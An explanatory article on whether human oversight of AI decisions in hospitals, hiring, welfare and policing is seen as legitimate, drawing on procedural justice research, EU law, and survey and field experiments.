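# When human oversight of AI lacks legitimacy with the people it is meant to protect

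## What does it mean for oversight of AI to be legitimate?

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement in which people decide on, supervise, review or audit what an AI system does. Laws and company policies require it partly to catch mistakes, and partly so that the people affected can accept the results. Those people find the results harder to accept when they distrust the humans who do the checking. Suppose a patient's mother complained of pain at the local hospital for months before anyone examined her properly. The hospital now uses an AI system to read scans, and it sends the patient a letter telling her not to worry, because a doctor will check the result. Whoever wrote the letter assumed she was worried about the AI, but she distrusts the hospital's doctors.

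Researchers call her attitude medical mistrust, the expectation that doctors or health systems will treat oneself or one's group badly. It may rest on good evidence. People can have similar expectations of police forces and welfare offices, which also use AI and promise that a human will look at the output. She might accept the check if the doctor worked under different rules or if a different doctor did it, but that would not necessarily mean the check found more tumours.

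### Forms of oversight

An overseer is anyone who holds a role in such an arrangement, and the roles differ. A doctor who reads a scan with the AI's suggestion on the screen is deciding with AI advice, while a supervisor lets the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "oversight" only for roughly the supervisor's role, in which at least one person supervises the system, typically with the authority to influence its behavior or its effects.

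An appeal reviewer comes in later, when somebody objects to a result. This role depends most directly on contestability, the ability of the person judged to challenge a decision and have it changed. Auditors look for patterns across many cases, such as whether a hiring tool rejects one group more often than another. New York City requires such bias audits for certain hiring tools, but an audit doesn't let a rejected applicant reopen her own case. Members of an oversight board may approve a system, set conditions for its use or end its use, and they may never see an individual file.

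Small differences in the human's role can matter a lot to the person being judged. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, distinguish two hiring arrangements that an employer could truthfully describe as "a human decides". In one, the AI makes suggestions about applicants and a human chooses. In the other, the AI screens applicants and a human chooses among those who pass. When the AI screens, no human sees the applications it rejects, so the human decision-maker doesn't help the rejected applicants, who are the people who would want one.

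### Trust, fairness and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone, expecting them to act competently and without ill will. Perceived fairness is a judgement about whether a decision's outcome, or the way someone reached it, was fair. Procedural justice is the fairness of the decision-making process, regardless of the outcome. Part of it is voice, the chance to put one's case to the person who decides.

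An authority has perceived legitimacy when the people affected believe that it has the right to decide and that they should accept it. It has normative legitimacy when it deserves that acceptance, whatever people believe. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between a descriptive and a prescriptive concept. He argues that descriptive legitimacy is in practice "essentially a matter of beliefs", because voters cannot verify how much influence they have. The patient is in much the same position, because she cannot see whether the doctor opened the scan.

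These four things come apart easily:

- The patient may trust her sister, a nurse in another town, to look at the scan, without supposing that her sister has any right to decide on the treatment.
- A reviewer at her insurance company may hear her out and weigh every document. She may call that fair and still think that an insurer has no business deciding who gets surgery.
- She may accept that the hospital's chief physician is entitled to decide, since somebody has to, while expecting him to treat her badly.
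- A scrupulous and properly appointed doctor may deserve her acceptance and get none of it, because of what his colleagues did to her mother.

A warm, attentive doctor who signs off every AI result without reading it is a more worrying case. His patient might trust him, think the process fair and accept his authority, even though he would not deserve any of this.

People may use a system without considering it legitimate. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States how legitimate they found AI hiring and whether they intended to apply to employers that use it. About 150 of them (7.8%) rated its legitimacy below the midpoint of a five-point scale but their intention to apply above it. This group was small, and across the whole sample the two ratings were fairly closely correlated (0.65). But job seekers can often apply elsewhere. The gap between using a system and accepting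 it could well be wider for people without an alternative, such as patients with only one hospital in reach or people who depend on a welfare office.

Political scientists also classify legitimacy by its source, and Engel describes three. Input legitimacy comes from being chosen to hold power by those entitled to give it, who in a democracy are the voters. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems, and throughput legitimacy comes from the procedure for making and applying rules. For the doctor who checks the scan, input legitimacy would depend on who appointed him, output legitimacy on how many tumours he finds, and throughput legitimacy on how he carries out the check.

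People's behaviour does not always reveal whether they want a say in decisions or just better decisions. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it as a tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could spend some of their earnings to have the recipient chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most participants also expected, correctly, to find the others' choices acceptable, and Engel and his co-researchers concluded that people were buying influence to steer the money, not for the sake of having a say. Similarly, some people who demand seats on an oversight board may want the seat itself, while others may only want better decisions.

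### Structure and composition

The structure of oversight is its rules and powers, such as who has the final say, whether one can appeal, and whether the overseer can stop the system. Its composition is who the overseers are, meaning their background, expertise, employer and experience of the system. The hospital could change the structure by offering the patient a second reading on request, or by requiring the doctor to study the scan before seeing the AI's answer. It could change the composition by finding her a doctor from her own neighbourhood, or by putting former patients on the committee that buys such systems. If her trust rises just because she sees someone like herself in the role, before that person has done anything, the gain comes from what scholars call symbolic representation.

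German constitutional law contains an older version of this contrast. As Engel explains it, an act of government should ideally have both substantive legitimacy, meaning that it rests on a decision of the elected legislature, and personal legitimacy, meaning that the official was appointed through a chain of appointments leading back to parliament. Personal legitimacy concerns who decides, but only in the sense of how that person got the post, not whether they resemble the people affected or have ever been in their position. People who object to "who" oversees an AI system might be objecting to how the overseer was appointed or to the person appointed, and these objections call for different remedies.

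In practice the two sides of the contrast are hard to pull apart. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risks only under four conditions, and these cut across it:

- *Causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, is mostly structure. A stop button has to work, and the organisation has to act when someone presses it.
- *Epistemic access*, knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what to do about it, depends on the information that the overseer gets. It also depends on the person, because some risks are invisible without social or cultural knowledge. A doctor with the complete file may still misread how a patient describes pain.
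- *Self-control* includes being able to keep paying attention, which a sufficiently dull job can make impossible for almost anyone.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk in the first place. That is a trait of the person, though an employer who rewards speed can wear it down.

An outside reviewer differs from a hospital's own doctor in two ways. She has a different employer, which is composition, and the hospital cannot dismiss her for disagreeing, which is structure. If patients prefer her, researchers cannot tell from that preference alone which difference the patients were responding to. Patients may also infer one from the other, and take an unfamiliar panel member as a sign that the panel has real power. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to vary composition and structure independently, which institutions rarely do.

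### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the requirement does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

The article is mostly about what overseers must be able to do. A provider has to supply the system in a form that lets them understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, two people with the necessary competence,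 training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, although the people identified in those settings may have the most reason to want a second check.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. The consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints, keeps the competence requirement. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for oversight. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when an Annex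 III system makes or assists a decision about them. These rules don't give those people a right to nominate or veto the overseer, or to be consulted about the choice. A hospital could read "competence" to include knowledge of the communities it serves, but the rules don't require it to.

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data processing. The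 law therefore guarantees voice and contestability, which are matters of structure. On composition, it settles only that the human intervention comes from the controller's side, which would not reassure the patient.

If a law authorises the automated decision, as it might for a welfare office, that law must set out its own safeguards. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says only that these safeguards "may include" human intervention. If a doctor really does decide on the scan, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply.

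The wording of Article 22 could still change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would have altered it. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the Council of member states that appeared to drop the alteration. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but talks on a final text had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own.

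### How experiments measure what people would accept

Much of the evidence on acceptance comes from survey experiments. Kulic, Griaznova and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive overview of a large-scale survey on inequality perceptions*, describe the two common types. In a vignette experiment, respondents judge short fictional scenarios whose key details vary at random. One group might read that a doctor checked the AI's result and another that nobody did. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare alternative profiles, often laid out as a table, with several features varying at once. Wang and colleagues gave each of their job seekers eight such comparisons and asked which hiring system they would prefer to be evaluated by. One pair looked like this:

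| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | A human, after AI suggestions |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful |
| Applicant can ask for a human evaluator at the outset | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected applicant can get a human re-review | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit for bias | No | No |

System B has a human in charge but three times as many wrongful rejections, so a respondent has to give something up. Because a computer sets every feature independently, systems that offer a re-review are otherwise the same, on average, as systems that do not. Any difference in how often people choose them is therefore the effect of the re-review. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability that a system is chosen when one version of a feature replaces another.

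Wang and colleagues found that the human re-review had an effect of 15.6 percentage points. Each pair has one winner, so the average system wins half the time, and systems with a re-review therefore won about 58% of their comparisons, while those without one won about 42%. These figures include pairs in which both systems or neither offered a re-review. When only one did, it won about 66% of the time.

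The effect averages over both which way people lean and how strongly they feel, so it does not show that two-thirds of job seekers want a right to re-review. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents always choose the system with a re-review, while the other 60 slightly prefer not to have one but still choose the system with one 45% of the time. The system with a re-review then gets 67 of 100 choices (40 plus 27), an effect of 0.17, although most respondents would rather not have a re-review.

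Conjoint designs can also show whether one feature matters more when another is present, for example whether people value a re-review more when the system makes more errors. Failing to detect a change in the effect may only mean that the sample was too small. Wang and colleagues therefore set a margin of 0.05 on the probability scale in advance and tested whether any change stayed within it.

The best-known test of whether such choices predict real behavior is encouraging. Many Swiss municipalities used referendums between 1970 and 2003 to decide which immigrants could become citizens, which left a record of real votes on real applicants (MIT News). *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared those votes with the results of survey experiments that used the same applicant characteristics. Paired conjoint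 designs came closest, with effects on average within two percentage points of those in the real votes.

But the Swiss voters were deciding about other people. According to theory reviewed in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, stated intentions may match behaviour less well when the personal risk is high, and a patient facing a hospital she fears has a lot at risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge further limits of the hiring experiment. Respondents could not reject both systems, they gave up nothing to use the features, and the table showed that a re-review existed but not who would carry it out or how well.

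Averages can also hide the views of the people whose acceptance is in doubt. If a feature has an effect of 0.20 among nine-tenths of a sample and −0.20 among the remaining tenth, the average effect is 0.16, which doesn't show that one group wants the opposite. A study can detect this disagreement only if it recruits enough members of that group and reports their answers separately.

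## Why do people accept decisions that go against them?

When courts, welfare offices and hospitals turn people down, some accept the answer, while others in the same position fight it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people care about how an authority reaches a decision, even when it goes against them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) lists replications from North America, Europe and Asia, in settings from policing to taxation.

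Researchers agree much less about why people want a fair procedure. One reason may be that it is more likely to get them the right result. In that case, the patient with the scan should prefer whichever check finds the most tumours. But people may also care about what a procedure implies about them, and then she might accept a doctor's reading partly because of how he dealt with her.

### Control over the process and over the decision

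Research on procedural justice began with a series of studies that the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker published in 1975 on how people in legal disputes judge procedures. They distinguished process control from decision control. Process control, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) define it, is how far people can present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is how much say they have in the decision itself. A defendant in an ordinary trial has a lot of process control but no decision control, and Thibaut and Walker argued that this can be enough for people to see the procedure as fair. According to Colquitt's summary of their work in *Organizational Justice* (2012), disputants considered a procedure fair when they could voice their concerns and so try to influence the result.

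Their explanation, which Chan, Bradford and Stott (2023) call the control model in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, assumed that people act out of self-interest. People who take a dispute to a judge give up the power to decide it, but they keep some indirect control by presenting evidence, which improves their chances of getting the outcome they think is right. On this account, the patient would want to tell the doctor about her mother's illness because he might then study the scan more closely. She would gain nothing from being invited to talk to him after he had signed the report.

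### Leventhal's six rules

Gerald Leventhal, also a psychologist, proposed a longer list in 1980. His six rules for a fair procedure are easiest to see in a welfare office where an AI system flags suspicious claims and a caseworker reviews them:

- *Consistency* means similar treatment and similar outcomes across people and over time. Two claimants with the same income should get the same answer.
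- *Bias suppression* means that the procedure prevents favouritism and other outside influences, for example by not paying caseworkers a bonus for refusals.
- *Accuracy* means that the procedure produces decisions of objectively good quality. The caseworker needs the right earnings record.
- *Correctability* means that people have opportunities to get an unfair or inaccurate decision corrected. It is roughly what lawyers call contestability.
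- *Representation* means that the people affected can take part in making the decision.
- *Ethicality* means that the process meets general standards of fairness and morality. A caseworker who tricks a claimant into an admission breaks this rule even if the admission is true.

Of these rules, only representation overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control. The rules can also conflict. For example, judges who fit each sentence to the offender are more accurate but less consistent, because they give different sentences for the same crime.

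In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler (1988) studied which criteria people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. He interviewed 652 Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year. Nearly half had called the police for help, just under a third had been stopped by them, and the rest had been to court. He asked how fair the procedure was overall, and then about each criterion separately. He measured impartiality in three ways (bias, honesty and effort), which brought the total to eight criteria. The weights below show how strongly each criterion predicted the overall fairness rating with the other seven held constant.

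| Criterion | What Tyler asked about | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to be fair | How hard the police or judge tried to be fair | 0.30 |
| Honesty | Whether officials lied or did anything improper | 0.23 |
| Ethicality | Politeness and concern for the person's rights | 0.21 |
| Representation | Chance to state one's case, influence on the decision | 0.17 |
| Quality of decision | Whether officials got the information they needed and brought the problem into the open | 0.17 |
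| Correctability | Whether the person knew of an agency to complain to | 0.14 |
| Lack of bias | Whether race, sex, age or similar traits affected the result, or officials took sides | 0.07 |
| Consistency | Comparison with past experience, expectations and other people | 0.04 (not significant) |

The criterion people relied on most was whether the official had tried to be fair, which requires a guess about someone else's intentions. People who lost relied on it even more than people who won. Tyler had expected the losers to look for bias or dishonesty instead.

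Consistency was the leading criterion in several earlier studies, but it hardly mattered in Tyler's. Tyler suspects that people don't know enough about comparable cases. It is hard, for example, to compare a speeding stop with a neighbour's noise complaint. Most people judged by an AI system have the same problem. A rejected job applicant never sees the other applications, so she cannot tell whether the system treated all applicants alike.

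The figure for correctability deserves less weight than it may seem to, because Tyler asked only whether people knew where to complain, not whether they had appealed or could appeal. Just a third knew, and on its own this knowledge had almost no correlation with perceived fairness (0.04). It mattered more among people who had been to court than among those who had dealt with the police.

Tyler also compared the effects of fairness and of getting what one wanted. Judgements of fairness explained about 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities after accounting for how favourable the result was, while favourable results explained only about 1% after accounting for fairness. This comparison may overstate the importance of fairness, because all the answers came from the same interview, and someone pleased with how their case ended may well remember the officer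 as having tried hard.

### What treatment implies about a person's standing

The control model doesn't easily explain why politeness matters so much, since a polite refusal is still a refusal. Lind and Tyler offered another explanation in their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*. People get part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, but they have few direct ways of finding out how those groups regard them. An official acts on behalf of the group, so people treat his conduct as evidence of this. If he listens and explains himself, they conclude that they are full members whose concerns count. They conclude the opposite if he cuts them off, and even a favourable ruling doesn't entirely undo that impression.

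*Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns* (Huo, Smith and colleagues, 1996) describes a version of the group-value, or relational, model in which people want to know whether an authority means well by them (benevolence), goes by the facts (neutrality), and treats them with the dignity due to a full member of the group (status recognition).

Separating the two explanations required giving people a say that could not affect the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley did this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). Students worked on a task for which the experimenter set a goal. One group could give their opinion before he set the goal, a second group could do so only after it was fixed, and a third group had no say. The students then rated how fair the process had been.

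Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest ratings, those who spoke too late gave lower ones, and those who never spoke gave the lowest. The gap between speaking early and speaking late suggests that people value influence, as Thibaut and Walker thought. But if influence were all they valued, speaking late should have been no better than silence. A defender of the control model could reply that some students hoped the experimenter would relent. But the researchers also asked how much control the students felt they had, and that feeling accounted for only part of the benefit of voice.

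These results appear to conflict with Engel's tax experiment, in which people seemed to want influence rather than a say for its own sake. Both could be right, because people may appreciate a hearing that changes nothing but still be unwilling to pay for one. Engel's participants had to spend their earnings, whereas a student gives up nothing by calling a procedure fair.

The result for the students who spoke too late also makes some people uneasy, because it suggests that an institution could raise its fairness ratings with a comment form that nobody reads. Critics charge that giving people a voice can pacify them without protecting them.

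### People who do not identify with the authority

In the relational model, people take an official's courtesy as a sign of their standing in a group only if they care about that group. Someone who sees the hospital as run by and for other people has little reason to care whether she counts as a member.

Huo and colleagues tested this by asking members of four ethnically based unions at a public-sector employer, through questionnaires, about a conflict with a supervisor. They analysed 221 conflicts in which the supervisor and employee had different ethnic backgrounds. Respondents rated how the supervisor had treated them (honesty, politeness, trying to do the right thing) and how favourable the outcome was. They also said how proud they were of their employer and of their ethnic group.

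The researchers split the respondents at the median on both kinds of pride and compared three of the resulting groups. The table shows how strongly treatment and outcome predicted whether people willingly accepted the supervisor's decision.

| Group | Weight of treatment | Weight of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Assimilators" (employer high, ethnic group low), 35 people | 0.50 | 0.24 (not significant) |
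| "Biculturalists" (both high), 73 people | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| "Separatists" (employer low, ethnic group high), 62 people | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.71 |

Strong attachment to one's own ethnic group made no difference as long as people also identified with their employer. When they didn't, decent treatment did almost nothing to make them accept a decision, and their acceptance depended almost entirely on the outcome.

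The table is striking, but it is based on few people, and only 29% of those who received the questionnaire returned it. "Separatist" is also too strong a label for someone whose pride in her employer is merely in the lower half of the sample. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, because people whom an organisation treats fairly may come to identify with it. The "separatists" could then include many employees who had been treated badly for a long time and had learned to give little weight to a supervisor's politeness. The researchers also excluded people who identified weakly with both groups, because the theory makes no prediction about them.

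People also seem to give less weight to how they are treated when the authority belongs to another ethnic group, according to a later review by Huo et al. (2005). The difference shrinks among people who identify with a wider group that includes both them and the authority. Two surveys support the second point, but one is the workplace survey just described. The other asked people about the police and other legal authorities.

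Later research on policing has not confirmed the condition. Chan and colleagues pooled 123 studies with about 200,000 respondents and found that identification is a mediator, meaning that fair treatment leads people to identify more with the police or with the community the police represent, which makes the police more legitimate in their eyes. They did not find that identification is a moderator, which would mean that fair treatment raises legitimacy more among people who already identify with either.

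The pooled result should count for more than the older finding, at least for the police, because it rests on 123 studies rather than one. The older finding still deserves some weight for two reasons. First, Huo and colleagues measured acceptance of a particular decision, while the policing studies measured the legitimacy of an institution. Second, a rival theory, uncertainty management, predicts the reverse pattern, in which people who are unsure of their relationship with an authority look harder for signs of fairness. If some people react one way and some the other, the average could be near zero.

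Chan and colleagues also criticise many of these studies for asking people how much they identify with their nation or community and assuming that the police represent it. Protesters may see the police as hostile outsiders attacking their community, in which case a question about national pride measures the wrong thing.

### Does it work equally across racial groups?

Tyler has long argued that different groups of people judge fairness by much the same criteria. In Chicago, he tested whether these criteria differed by race, sex, age, education, income, politics or prior views of the authorities. Five of the 64 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

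The most direct survey test is *Is the Effect of Procedural Justice on Police Legitimacy Invariant?* (Wolfe, Nix and colleagues, 2016). It analysed 1,681 questionnaires from four neighbourhoods of a city in the southeastern United States, where 47% of respondents belonged to a racial minority, most of them African American. Residents who thought the police were fair were more likely to trust them and to feel obliged to obey them. Neither link differed significantly by race. Fairness was more closely tied to trust among recent victims of crime, the only group that stood out.

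Wolfe and colleagues' failure to find a difference between groups doesn't prove that there is none, a caveat that also applies to the conjoint experiments, and their sample included only 14 Hispanic respondents. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In New York, fairness had a larger effect on legitimacy among racial and ethnic minorities than among white residents. Among ethnic minorities in Australia, how well the police did their job mattered more for trust than how fairly they behaved, and studies in Ghana and South Africa also found effectiveness more important. Wolfe and colleagues suggest, based on the Ghanaian result, that groups with a strained history with the police may care more about effectiveness. Huo and colleagues found something similar among their "separatists".

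An experiment by Johnson, Wilson and colleagues (2017), reported in *Race and Perceptions of Police*, had less comfortable results than the American survey. Each of the 546 participants watched one of six videos of a simulated traffic stop. The officer behaved fairly, unfairly or neutrally, and the driver was either white or African American. Fair behaviour improved viewers' ratings of the officer's conduct, but by more when the driver was white. Black viewers also gave the police lower ratings overall.

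Even if a respectful encounter raised everyone's trust by the same amount, people who started with less trust would still end with less. Their low trust may come from problems that no single officer can fix. Survey research from 2020, in *Centering race in procedural justice theory*, found that people who believed that the police both over-police and under-police Black communities tended to question police legitimacy, regardless of their views on procedural justice. This held for both Black and white participants, and especially for those who identified with Black Lives Matter. Their complaint was about where the police go and whom they neglect, which an officer's courtesy does not address.

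### Training the police to be fair

Nearly all the surveys so far measured perceived fairness and legitimacy at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Someone who already respects the police may see an officer as fairer than someone else would. *The process based model of policing revisited* (2025), which followed the same people over time, found some sign of this. Between two of its survey waves, people's earlier sense of obligation to obey predicted how fair they later found the police. The study suggests that the strong effects in the literature may be due in large part to the use of one-off surveys.

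A better test is to change what officers do and see whether residents notice. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) did this in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They picked 40 crime hot spots in each city, all residential street segments, and randomly chose half for the procedural justice approach. They also paired 28 patrol officers by background and randomly chose one from each pair for 40 hours of training on voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. The training included role-play and sessions on the history of distrust. The other 14 officers got half a day on hot-spot tactics. Both groups then patrolled their assigned streets for nine months.

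Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions. They found that the trained officers gave people more chance to speak, acted more neutrally and showed more respect. The overall difference was 0.39 standard deviations, which researchers usually class as small to moderate. The difference in disrespectful behaviour was larger, at 0.51. Trained officers made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets fell by 14% during the trial relative to the comparison streets, so the gentler style does not seem to have led to more crime.

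Interviewers surveyed about seven households per street before the trial and tried to do the same afterwards, but the pandemic forced them to use the telephone in Houston, and they reached fewer households there. After the trial, residents on the two sets of streets differed little in how fair they found the police, or in how legitimate they found them on their street or in the city. All three differences were around 0.1 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance.

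Residents' views did differ on two narrower questions. Fewer people than on the comparison streets came to think that the police harassed residents (a difference of 0.47) or used too much force (0.34). More than half of the difference on harassment arose because opinions got worse on the comparison streets. Weisburd and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which can only detect an effect in the expected direction. With the stricter two-tailed test, the result on force would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

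Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the standard theory that fair policing leads to legitimacy. In that theory, officers behave fairly, people perceive this, and their perception makes them see the police as legitimate. The second step failed in this trial, because officers behaved more fairly but residents did not perceive it. The trial therefore barely tested whether perceived fairness leads to legitimacy.

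A plain explanation for why they didn't is that the officers in the programme supplied only about half of the police time on their streets, and many residents may never have spoken to one of them. The effects are clearer among people who do meet trained officers. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports on a systematic review of 28 studies of such training. People who dealt with officers in the training programmes had 1.47 times the odds of reporting fair treatment and 1.75 times the odds of reporting satisfaction or confidence. The figure for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant. The evidence that training builds legitimacy is therefore thin, but it doesn't show that training fails to build it.

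### What the theory predicts about structure and composition

Procedural justice is only partly a theory of structure, though people often read it as entirely that. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (Tyler et al.) divides it into the fairness of decision-making, which covers voice and neutrality, and the fairness of interpersonal treatment, which covers trust and respect. An institution can write much of the first part into its rules by guaranteeing a hearing, requiring reasons and setting up an appeal. If that were the whole theory, we would expect patients to accept any doctor who followed the right procedure.

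The other half depends on the person making the decision. In Chicago, the best predictor of whether people judged a procedure fair was whether they thought the official had tried to be fair, and a rule can make a doctor listen without making him care. A doctor from any background can mean well, but people cannot see his motives and have to infer them. Tyler points out that inferring character from a single meeting is difficult and unreliable. Under AI oversight, a patient may never meet the doctor who checks her scan, and everything she believes about him may come from what she knows about the hospital. Who employs him and what his colleagues did to her mother could then easily matter more to her than the procedure.

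The policing trial suggests the same is true of overseers who work out of sight. A hospital could have its doctors check every scan carefully and gain no trust from it, because patients would never see the checking. A ten-minute conversation with a patient might build more trust than a second reading of the scan, even though the second reading might find more tumours.

The theory does not predict that people need an overseer who shares their background. Any overseer can be benevolent, neutral and respectful, and people of different races mostly seem to want the same things from an overseer. A shared background could still help if people give less weight to good treatment from an outsider, as Huo et al. report. It should then help least among people who already feel that the institution is theirs.

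The control model and the relational model differ most over a reviewer who listens but cannot change the result. The relational model predicts that her listening will make people somewhat more willing to accept the decision, while the control model predicts no effect. Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment tests this kind of difference. But the relational prediction only covers people who care what the institution thinks of them. If Huo and colleagues are right, people who don't care will judge a reviewer by how often she overturns a decision.

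## Does putting a human in charge make an AI decision acceptable?

In most experiments, people prefer AI decisions that involve a human to those that don't. How much they care depends on what the human does, and sometimes on how the researchers ask. In the experiments below, participants read about a human reviewer or a bank employee but learn nothing about that person's race, gender or past dealings with people like them. The results are therefore about how oversight is set up, not who carries it out.

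### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues independently varied six features of a hiring system. The table shows how much each changed the probability that a job seeker would choose the system.

| Change to the hiring system | Change in probability of choice |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides, instead of the AI alone (both roles combined) | 0.272 |
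| – after AI suggestions | 0.287 |
| – among applicants who pass AI screening | 0.257 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human re-review (appeal) | 0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluator at the outset (opt-out) | 0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Putting a human in charge affected choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The difference between the two effects, 0.272 and 0.285, could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues point out that such effects are not exchange rates, so the result doesn't mean job seekers would accept three times as many wrongful rejections in return for a human. Both features still mattered a great deal. Systems in which the AI decided alone were chosen in only 32% of their comparisons, and systems that wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants were chosen in 36%.

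The difference between the two human roles mattered surprisingly little to job seekers. With AI screening, no human can rescue an application that the AI rates poorly, yet this arrangement gained nearly as much over AI alone as having a human see every application. The gap was only 0.030, and it did not grow as the AI made more mistakes, even though a human who sees everything would then help most. Respondents apparently liked reading that a human decides, and thought less about whether that human would ever see their own application. An employer could therefore win most of the goodwill even if no human sees the applications that the AI rejects.

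*Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar preference in four studies. People in the role of a job applicant rated algorithm-driven recruitment as less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not an algorithm assisted the humans.

### Do people want an appeal because it corrects mistakes?

People might value an appeal because it improves their chances (the control model of procedural justice) or because it shows that they count (the relational model). If they value it for correcting mistakes, they should value it more when there are more mistakes to correct. When a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants instead of 10%, three times as many have a wrongful rejection to appeal.

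In the hiring experiment, the value of an appeal changed by only 0.001 between the lowest and the highest error rate. The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a change of 0.05 or more in either direction, a margin they had set in advance. A measure passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. The interval for the appeal ran from −0.020 to 0.022, so it passed easily. The opt-out, the explanation and the bias audit also passed.

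The value of human involvement did not rise with the error rate, although the error-correction account predicts that it should. It was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. A different statistical model did not confirm the slight overall drop, and Wang and colleagues give it little weight.

Error correction alone fits the result for appeals badly, as a rough calculation shows. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections was worth about 0.014. If applicants expected an appeal to correct half of all wrongful rejections, it would be equivalent to cutting the error rate by 5 points when the rate was 10%, worth 0.07, and by 15 points when it was 30%, worth 0.21. That rise of 0.14 is far outside the margin. To fit the data, applicants would have to expect an appeal to correct at most about one in thirteen wrongful rejections, but then it would be worth only about 0.02 on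 average, not 0.156.

This is decent evidence that people want an appeal for reasons beyond correcting mistakes, but Wang and colleagues raise two other explanations that they cannot rule out. Applicants may trust an appeal less when the company running it makes more mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for one. They may also take the existence of an appeal as a sign that the system performs better than its stated error rate suggests. The researchers add that distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern as a concern for one's standing.

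Respondents may simply have counted the advantages in each column of the table without thinking about how they fit together. The opt-out result fits this explanation somewhat, because respondents valued the option to ask for a human evaluator just as much when a human was already in charge. The option might seem nearly redundant in that case, though some respondents may have seen it as a way to avoid the AI altogether. The experiment also included no error rate below 10%, so it doesn't show whether people would want an appeal against a system that is almost always right.

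### A supervising human who made no difference

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a quite different result for human involvement. Their 267 participants each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, who applied online for a bank loan and was rejected a few hours later. In some versions the AI decided alone, while in others a bank employee oversaw the decision if the AI's confidence was low. Kim either could not contest the rejection, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a human not previously involved to make a completely new decision. The versions also differed in whether the bank explained the rejection and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

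Participants rated the fairness of the procedure by answering seven questions based on criteria from Thibaut and Walker and from Leventhal. The chance to contest the decision clearly raised their ratings. The supervising employee had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if he had no effect as if he had some effect. Participants also rated how well the bank had informed Kim, and explanations improved that rating. The purpose of the loan affected neither rating.

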